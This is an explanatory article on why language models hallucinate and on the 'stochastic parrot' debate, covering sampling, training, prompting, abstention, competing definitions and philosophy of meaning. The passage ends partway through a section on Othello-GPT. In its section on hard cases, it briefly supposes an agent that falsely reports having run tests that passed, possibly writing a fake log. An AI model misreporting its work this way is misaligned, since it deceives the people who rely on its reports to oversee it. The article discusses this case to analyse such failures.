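# Hallucination and stochastic parroting in language models, and what better prompts can and cannot fix

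## How does a language model write, and what can a prompt change?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code. The models have two well-known faults. They sometimes produce plausible falsehoods worded as fact, which researchers call hallucination. They also sometimes repeat a familiar phrase or pattern where the task called for something else. This is called parroting, after a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots".

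People usually respond to either fault by rewriting the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives to the model. This often removes the bad answer, but it does not necessarily make the model less likely to produce others like it. The reason lies in how a model generates text.

### One token at a time

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks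 one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of several hundred words takes at least several hundred picks, each of which depends on the prompt and everything the model has already produced.

The words "She was born on" could follow a passage about Marie Curie, whose birthday, 7 November, appears in encyclopedias, or one about an imaginary village librarian whose birthday, 9 October, a local newspaper printed once. The probabilities below are invented, and each date counts as one token, although a real model would need several.

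| Next token | Marie Curie | The librarian |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 0.9600 | 0.003 |
| 12 May | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 22 February | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| 9 October | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| The other 361 dates together | 0.0397 | 0.976 |

For Curie, the correct date is by far the most probable. For the librarian, no date reaches 2%, and the correct one has a probability of 0.3%. The program still picks something to follow "on", and whatever it picks reads as smoothly as the sentence about Curie. A reader can't tell from "She was born on 22 February" that the date had a probability of 0.8%.

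The rule for picking a token is a separate setting. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, but Jurafsky and Martin note that it produces generic and repetitive prose. Most systems therefore sample, which means they draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling gives Curie's birthday correctly 96 times in 100, but three runs for the librarian will nearly always give three different dates. Kalai and colleagues got this result from a real model in May 2025, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the true date is in autumn.

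Developers can control how random sampling is with a number called the temperature. The model gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over all tokens, where τ is the temperature. In the textbook's example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Raising τ to 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. In the librarian example, a temperature of 0.1 makes the model answer 12 May about nine times in ten, which is more consistent but still wrong.

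Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that a peaked distribution may reach that total with two tokens, while a flat one needs dozens or hundreds. The distribution for Curie reaches it with one date, but the librarian's needs more than 300, so top-p removes hardly any of the wrong dates.

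### Where the probabilities come from

The model calculates the probabilities from the text using constants called weights. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 600 billion of them. Training sets their values.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and computes probabilities for the next token at each position. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, while a probability of 0.95 gives a penalty of only 0.05. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection.

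Nobody marks the statements in the training text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and must approximate the overall pattern. Spelling follows rules that recur in every document, so large models rarely misspell words. Curie's birthday also recurs, but the librarian's does not, and no rule would let anyone work it out from other birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that such one-off facts lead a pretrained model to make false statements even when its training text contains no errors.

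A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but rather awkward as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by adjusting its weights further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They then use pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one, or other kinds of reward, to make preferred replies more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international team of researchers, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

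Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay the same until the developer releases a newly trained version. An ordinary conversation does not change them, however often the user corrects a mistake.

### What a prompt changes

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) uses a standard notation, P_θ(y | x), for the probability of an output y given a prompt x and weights θ. Training changes θ, while a new prompt changes x. Jurafsky and Martin likewise explain that prompting leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the text and the temporary values that the network computes from it.

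That is no small power. Swapping the librarian's name for Curie's is also a change of prompt, and it turns a flat spread into a sharp peak. Prompt engineering is the craft of finding the text that gets better output from the same weights, and most of it comes down to a few devices:

- Instructions state the task and often the form of the answer, as in a request to translate a sentence into Hindi.
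- Roles give the model a character to write as; *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, has "travel writer" among its examples.
- Worked examples put a few solved cases ahead of the new one, and they can help even when their answers are wrong, apparently because they demonstrate the task and the format.
- Requests to reason step by step lead the model to write out intermediate steps, which then become part of the text on which the final answer depends.
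- Requests to abstain give the model an alternative to answering, such as "I don't know".
- System prompts are standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages; the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words.

Writing out steps can help a model reach a correct answer that it might miss by answering directly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. But writing out steps can't produce the librarian's birthday, because the model lacks that fact.

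Retrieval can supply the fact by fetching documents, for example through a web search, and placing them in the prompt. If a search finds the newspaper notice, the probability of 9 October might jump from 0.003 to 0.95. In a new conversation without the notice, the probability is again spread flat across the possible dates. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) sorts remedies for hallucination into four families: prompts, retrieval, reasoning techniques and training. Only training changes the weights.

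### Abstention and calibration

When no document is available, the best reply about the librarian gives no date. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and also counts milder forms such as expressing uncertainty. Abstaining from every query would be easy but useless. Users want a model that abstains on the librarian and answers on Curie, which requires a usable estimate of the chance of being right.

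Calibration is how closely such estimates match the results. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the usual test, which is that answers with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Similarly, it should rain on about three in ten of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. With a calibrated model, a developer can set a confidence threshold, say 75%, and have the model answer only above it.

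Calibration alone does not stop hallucination, though. The invented figures for the librarian could be perfectly calibrated, with 12 May correct for one in a hundred people like her, and sampling from them would still produce a false date almost every time. Later training can also make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards.

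### One failure and the tendency behind it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the librarian's birthday, and the chatbot has a 0.95 probability of replying with a date and a 0.05 probability of replying "I don't know". The user gets 12 May, finds out that it is wrong, and adds a line to the prompt: "If you are not sure, say so." Suppose this line cuts the probability of a date to 0.40. The user tries again, sees "I don't know", and concludes that the problem is gone.

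The relative probabilities of the dates have not changed. The probability of 12 May has dropped from 0.0095 to 0.0040, and that of the true date from about 0.0029 to 0.0012, so the ratio is still ten to three. A date will appear in four runs out of ten, and it is as likely to be wrong as before. The old odds may well return if the user later leaves out the extra line or asks about the librarian's brother in the middle of a long conversation. Different wording can also lead to a different false answer. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts a company's quarterly profit at $3.7 billion under one phrasing of the question and at $4.1 billion under another.

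The wrong date that the user saw is a visible failure, which means a wrong output under a particular prompt. The underlying tendency is how likely a model with weights θ is to fail in that way across all the prompts and conversations it is given, including repeated runs. It equals the sum over prompts x of μ(x) · P_θ(failure | x), where μ(x) is how often prompt x occurs. Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate in this form. A user who rewrites one prompt and looks at one reply learns a little about one term of the sum.

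A developer can do more than a single user, because a line in the system prompt reaches every conversation. This shifts μ, and false dates may become much rarer in practice. The improvement lasts as long as the line stays in place and still works whatever users type after it.

A prompt that makes a model abstain more often can also make it abstain when it shouldn't. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models decide to act, for example by calling a software tool, using two measures from signal-detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes cases where it should act from cases where it should not. The criterion is how much evidence the model needs before it acts. On one test, two models had nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

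Answering a question is also an action, and a prompt can change how often a model does it. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions about people like Curie and 95% of those about people like the librarian, and a new prompt cuts the 95% to 40%. If the prompt changed only the model's threshold for answering, the standard formula implies that answers about people like Curie also fall, to about 67%, so the user gets fewer false answers but also loses true ones. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on questions that depend on knowledge. Models were more accurate when they had to answer than when they could decline, and the paper attributes the difference to caution rather than any loss of ability.

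A real prompt can shift both the criterion and sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by an AI. Changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14. Sensitivity shifted detectably in 28 of 72 comparisons, but in no consistent direction. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that adding one line to the prompt raised the abstention rate of small open models from 20% to 91%, but that then raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

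## What counts as a hallucination?

In November 2025, three chatbots gave three different answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?", and all three were made up. Almost any researcher would call them hallucinations. Researchers disagree about cases where the user also supplies a document, including those where the answer is true but isn't in the document.

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which defines hallucinations as "perception-like experiences that occur without an external stimulus". Machine translation researchers borrowed the word for fluent output that has lost its connection to the sentence being translated, and summarisation researchers used it for details that the original article did not support. In both fields, hallucinating meant departing from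 a source text. A chatbot often gets only a question, so the word now also covers false statements about the world.

### The source text and the world

Researchers now distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts. In Brunello's example, a model receives a passage that says the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres (1,083 feet) tall and answers that it is 1,083 metres tall. That answer is neither faithful nor factual. If the passage had said 1,083 metres, the same answer would be faithful but still false.

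A second distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by computer systems and one by a journalist, and marked every phrase in the summaries that the article did not support. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. One summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which was an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combined things the article mentioned. Another called Goldsmith "Nigel", which was extrinsic because that name does not appear in the article.

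Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. "Nigel Goldsmith" is intrinsic under this definition because the article gives the man's name as Zac. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The rates of extrinsic hallucination reported in two papers can therefore measure different things.

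Some unsupported details are true. The Goldsmith article didn't give the year of the election, but one system correctly added "2016", and so did the journalist. Maynez and colleagues call such additions factual hallucinations and accept them if they improve the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

Two newer definitions are meant for chatbots. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into those that conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established knowledge. Their example of a conflict with earlier text is a reply that introduces Adam Silver as head of the NBA and a few sentences later calls him Stern, his predecessor's name. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response.

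The PGGB question shows the differences. In genetics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes at once. A chatbot might confidently expand the letters as "Public Gas Grid Board", a name made up for this example, or it might give the right name even though the user's document contains only the initials.

| Definition | Wrong name, no document | Wrong name, document has the right one | Right name, document has only the initials |
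|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Does not apply | Extrinsic | Extrinsic but factual |
| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Does not apply | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conflicts with facts | Conflicts with input | Conflicts with input |
| Kalai and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

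The last column matters in practice. A hospital that wants summaries of its patient records needs to catch every detail that is not in the records, even if it happens to be true. Someone who wants to know what PGGB means only needs the right answer. A definition that serves both has to depend on the task. A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or goes beyond material the model was supposed to stick to.

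### Why the definitions disagree

Hallucination is hard to define even for very simple tasks. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) considers a program that turns a database entry for a cheap Italian restaurant into a sentence. One existing scheme puts "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" in the same category, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the entry. Another scheme separates those two but groups "a veggie restaurant" with "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", even though the first omits that the restaurant is cheap and Italian.

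Van Deemter's repair is to ask two questions: does the sentence follow from the entry, and does the entry follow from the sentence?

- If both follow, the sentence matches the entry.
- If only the sentence follows, it is too weak, as in "an Italian restaurant", which leaves out the price.
- If only the entry follows, the sentence is too strong, as in "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant".
- If neither follows, the sentence may be logically independent of the entry ("a veggie restaurant") or contradict it ("an affordable Norwegian restaurant").

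This works well when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so being weaker than its source is not a fault. The PGGB question has no input to express, so an evaluator has to judge whether the answer is true. This is feasible for an abbreviation, but van Deemter doubts that anyone can always judge the truth of a political essay objectively.

Researchers also differ on whether claims that nobody can check count as hallucinations. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook phrases such as "amazing atmosphere", because a customer could hardly prove them false in court. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, but concede that this is disputed. Under their standard, an idea for a research paper would be a hallucination even if the user had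 asked for one, because it can't be verified.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such differences to three choices that authors often leave unstated: the reference world used to judge the output, the inputs the model can see, and the policy for resolving conflicts between sources. If a company's handbook uses PGGB for its Public Gas Grid Board, a chatbot answering staff questions should give that name, but one helping geneticists should not. We can judge either chatbot's answer only after deciding which source takes priority.

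A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how serious an error is. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) compares two mistakes in a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, but the same false report about the patient's wife probably would not. Answers can also be partly right. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three made up a title, but ChatGPT named the correct university.

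These disputes affect what researchers measure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness. The paper re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that the methods mostly measured expressed uncertainty, giving higher hallucination scores to replies like "I don't know" than to confident errors. A developer who relied on such scores could end up suppressing honest replies.

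Kalai and colleagues leave the definition open. They split the set of all plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E, and the error rate is the total probability of the strings in E. For the PGGB question, E would contain "Public Gas Grid Board" and every other wrong expansion, while V would contain the right one and "I don't know". Someone with another definition can split the strings differently, and the paper's theorems about training still apply as long as the training text contains nothing from E.

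This approach ignores the degree of error, so a biography with one wrong date falls into E just as one with twenty does. Kalai and colleagues agree that degrees would be more natural. The split also ignores anything the user meant but did not write. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an accurate answer about mobiles, the mistake cannot be identified from the prompt and reply alone.

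### Hard cases

A citation can name a real paper and still be a hallucination. Suppose a model correctly describes what PGGB does but cites a genetics paper that never mentions the program. The citation falsely implies that the paper supports the description. Someone has to read the paper to catch this error, because checking that it exists is not enough.

Agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running programs, can make false statements about their own work. An agent may report that it ran a set of tests and they all passed, when it never ran them. That report is false even if the code would have passed, and a reader can check it against the log of the agent's commands. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* treats agents similarly. For an agent that works on web pages, the reference world is the actual page, and a mismatch between the page and what the agent says about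 it is an "observation hallucination".

A falsehood copied from the web is harder to classify. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model may have picked this up from its training text. The statement is a hallucination if the word covers any false output. But another common definition, which Kalai and colleagues mention, covers only output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt, and so excludes a claim copied from the data. The origin of the error makes no difference to the reader, but it matters to a developer, who might remove the Great Wall error by cleaning the training text and could not fix the PGGB answers that way.

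Fiction is easy to classify if the definition of hallucination requires that a statement be presented as fact. Maynez and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any invention, when they remark that open-ended writing requires a model to hallucinate. Under the stricter definition, a requested novel about corruption at the Public Gas Grid Board contains no hallucinations. But if the model adds an afterword about the real history of gas regulation and makes up the dates, those dates are hallucinations.

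Some schemes also count failures to follow instructions as hallucinations. Brunello describes a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and does not contradict the prompt. It is better described as parroting, since the model answers a familiar question instead of translating it.

### Confabulation, fabrication or bullshit?

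Many critics dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model perceives something. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) reports that Smith and colleagues argued in 2023 for "confabulation", the term for a disorder in which patients produce false memories without trying to deceive anyone. This term fits the PGGB answers rather well, because the right name is missing and something plausible fills the gap. It fits less well when a model garbles a document in its prompt, because the correct information is in that document. It also replaces a comparison to human perception with one to human memory.

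"Fabrication" avoids the medical comparison and suits invented citations, but in everyday English it implies deliberate invention. It also has a narrower technical use in the scheme Brunello describes, where a "factual fabrication" is a claim that nobody can verify, such as one about unicorns roaming Atlantis around 10,000 BC.

A provocative proposal is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs, a bullshitter does not care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* credits Hicks, Humphries and Slater with applying the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

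*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents, meaning beings with intentions and attitudes, and that a language model is not one. The soft version is meant to avoid this objection, because a thing without attitudes can't care about truth. That is also true of a spreadsheet, though, and few people would call a correct sum bullshit.

Another difficulty is that bullshit need not be false, as the Frankfurt passage quoted by Language Log indicates. If everything a model writes is bullshit because of how the model works, then "PanGenome Graph Builder" is as much bullshit as "Public Gas Grid Board". The word may be a fair warning about the source, but we can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge asks for memorable concepts aimed at specific problems instead of blanket moral judgements, which seems right for anyone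 trying to measure errors.

Indifference to truth is also a doubtful description of what happens inside a model. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its statements are accurate. Developers could try to use these signals, although their presence does not show that the model cares about truth.

### Hallucination and lying

Under the traditional definition, lying is saying something you believe is false with the intention that someone else believe it. The three wrong expansions of PGGB are not evidence of that belief or that intention. To show that a chatbot lied, we would need evidence that it had the right name available and gave another to mislead. People disagree about whether language models can have beliefs and intentions at all, but a false statement alone wouldn't show that a human lied either.

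The agent that reported tests it never ran looks less innocent, but its final message can be the same whether it was deceiving or hallucinating. Deception becomes a serious possibility if its notes show that it noticed the tests hadn't been run and then wrote a fake log. If it merely produced the kind of closing message that usually follows a programming task, hallucination is the better description.

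People can also mislead with true statements, in which a fact-checker would find no hallucination. Van Deemter borrows the example of a speaker who boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that it is almost bankrupt.

### What would count as a cure?

Each name suggests a different remedy. If models hallucinate, the natural response is to connect them to reality through searches and documents. If they confabulate, they should learn to leave gaps unfilled. If they fabricate, someone should check their output, as an editor checks a reporter's sources. If they are indifferent to truth, better documents won't fix that, and developers would have to change what training rewards. These are only suggestions, and a good metaphor isn't evidence that the remedy works.

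Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends on how it is defined. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a proof that hallucination is inevitable. The proof assumes a function f that gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s. A model h hallucinates if, however much it is trained, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one input. For any computable model, the proof constructs a function f that the model fails to match on at least one input. Under this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else.

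Kalai and colleagues say instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is compatible with the first claim. No model can answer every question correctly, but that doesn't mean it has to state falsehoods. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to the PGGB question fails to match f but tells the user nothing untrue.

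## What does it mean to call a language model a stochastic parrot?

"Stochastic parrot" describes the language model itself, whether its answers are right or wrong, while a hallucination is a fault in a particular answer. No single answer can therefore show whether a model is a stochastic parrot.

The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance, as sampling the next token does, and a parrot repeats speech without knowing what it means. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger language models. It cites an estimate that designing and training a single translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It also warns that text from the web overrepresents the views of privileged groups, and advises developers to collect only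 as much text as they can document. The paper became famous when Google fired two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

Bender and colleagues call a language model a stochastic parrot because they see it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves by picturing a writer who wants to tell them something, even when there is no writer. Such mistakes can do harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew.

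Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, writes in *Stochastic Parrots* (2026) that she has followed the phrase on social media for five years. She said in 2026 that she and her co-authors had meant it for language models, not for all AI, and not as an insult. The definition does mention only language models, and a program that predicts the shape of a protein doesn't stitch words together. Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Mitchell's essay *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) explains that the phrase named an error in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. Still, the word "haphazardly" in the definition is hardly neutral, and it is easy to see why many readers took the phrase as an insult.

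### Form, meaning and an octopus

The 2021 paper takes most of its argument about meaning from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use language to get across. The relation contains the pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. They define understanding as recovering i from e.

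Listeners need more than the dictionary to understand what a speaker means. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you can learn from a dictionary that Napoleon was an emperor, but you need to know something about portraits and what photographers want to work out that you should put your hand inside your coat.

Bender and Koller argue from these definitions that a learner given only text can't work out the intents behind it, however much text it gets, because text contains only the expressions. They compare this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary without already knowing any Chinese.

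They illustrate the argument with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. It also notices which words turn up in similar contexts. It has never seen any of the things the two people write about.
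3. The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it could be improved. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied.
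5. A bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never understood anything and that A supplied the meaning of its replies. They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear makes the argument look like a prediction that text-only learners will fail in emergencies. That prediction is fairly weak, because the web is full of advice about bears, and an octopus that had read all of it could send A something useful without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller reply that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But this assumes the octopus can only memorise. If it can generalise, it may be able to give good advice, and the question is then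 whether it understands that advice.

### Three claims in one phrase

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post from 2026, counts at least seven claims people make with the phrase. They range from the idea that a model only looks up which word tends to follow another, to the idea that it lacks a soul. The post suggests that Bender and colleagues' 2021 definition fits the first claim. That seems uncharitable, because they explicitly contrast newer models with older ones that looked at only a few preceding words. But the post is right that critics can lose an argument about one claim and switch to another under the same name.

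Three claims matter most for anyone trying to fix a model's answers:

- **Training:** the model learned from linguistic form alone.
- **Meaning:** it therefore has no access to meaning and no intent to communicate.
- **Output:** it recombines frequent patterns and goes wrong where they don't fit.

Only the claim about output describes a failure that users can observe. We can test it by slightly changing a familiar task and seeing whether the model still gives the familiar answer. The evidence is mixed. BERT, a 2018 model, fell to chance accuracy on one reasoning test after researchers added copies of the examples with one part negated, so that particular words no longer hinted at the answer. But current models do research mathematics at expert level.

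The claim about training concerns a model's history, which we learn from its developer, not from its replies. The claim about meaning is even harder to test, because it applies equally to good and bad answers. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball. The comparison goes too far, because a Magic 8 Ball gives the same spread of answers whatever you ask it, while a model's accuracy depends on the question, even if the model means nothing by its answers. A model can be right nearly every time about Marie Curie's birthday and almost never about an obscure librarian's.

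For the same reason, no prompt can affect the claims about training or meaning. A prompt can't change what a model learned from, and it adds only more linguistic form. Even live information reaches the model as text. *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026), a close reading of the 2021 definition, gives the example of a model that looks up whether a train has left. The timetable makes the model more useful, but Salvaggio sees little change at the level of meaning, because the model is still responding to text with text.

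Bender and Koller discuss one possible exception. A user can paste in an article, add "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"), and get a summary. They say one could see this as finding summaries without understanding them, or argue that specifying what the cue means supplies something beyond form. On either view, deleting the cue leaves the model unchanged. Someone who rewrites a prompt until the answer is right learns about the model's output, but not whether the model understands.

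### Words with a history

Several objections have been made to the inference from how a model is trained to whether its words have meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this.

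According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano, unlike anything the ants trace, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. Similarly, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they say something false when they call an elm a beech. This view, called externalism, has been influential in the philosophy of language since the 1970s. If it is right, text is more than bare form. The name "Peano" in a model's training data has the same history as the name Luke read, and the model doesn't need to have met Peano any more than Luke does.

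Whether a model can say anything false depends partly on whether it is a stochastic parrot. The ants' tracks can't be false, because they aren't about anyone. If a model's sentences are like the tracks, then a hallucination is, strictly speaking, a false reading by the user, who supplies the meaning as A did for the octopus's messages. The user ends up misinformed either way, so a developer measuring errors can leave the question open.

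Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller ask a slightly different question, which is whether a model can learn which words go with which things. Mandelkern and Linzen's own question is whether the model's words are connected to those things at all, whatever it has learned. Both pairs could be right. Luke refers to Peano even though he can't tell Peano from Gödel, and many hallucinations fit that description well.

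Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a language community, and whether it can have even the implicit intention to use words as others do that we credit to small children. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models are members of the community but hold that their words refer anyway. They think even the old programs that looked only a few words back produced meaningful text. If so, we learn very little about how good a model is from the fact that its text has meaning.

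### Meaning as a web of concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) questions whether meaning depends on links to objects. "Justice" has meaning without any object to point to, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to one kind of object. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see and stamps that ants make out of scent, and we would recognise them all because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. The meaning depends on how the concept relates to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains a great deal of evidence about such relations, because people who had the concepts wrote it.

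On this account, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people who lived before modern chemistry didn't know that water was H₂O, but the word "water" still meant something to them.

Bender and Koller had already answered a version of this objection. They accept that a model's internal representations capture similarities between words, but call this only a weak reflection of meaning and note that it wouldn't be enough to build a coconut catapult. They argue that relations among symbols leave out the main function of language, which is to convey intents. Their definition of meaning also covers some of Piantadosi and Hill's examples, such as "perpetual motion machine", because it ties meaning to intents, which can concern a bank account or a purely imaginary world.

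Piantadosi and Hill also have a reply about intents. They argue that if a model's internal states are related to one another in the right way, its sentences express those states, which is one kind of intent. They also think large models probably plan implicitly while producing text. This is a conjecture, and it needs evidence from inside models.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bender and Koller write that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", though incompletely, and Piantadosi and Hill agree that models lack much of what people know. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a system must learn before we count what it has learned as meaning.

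### A board inside the model

The 2021 paper also claims that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea on a very small world, the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random moves. Each move was a token such as E3, and the model got neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

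On Othello games it had not seen, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising the training games could not explain this. When Li and colleagues trained a model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

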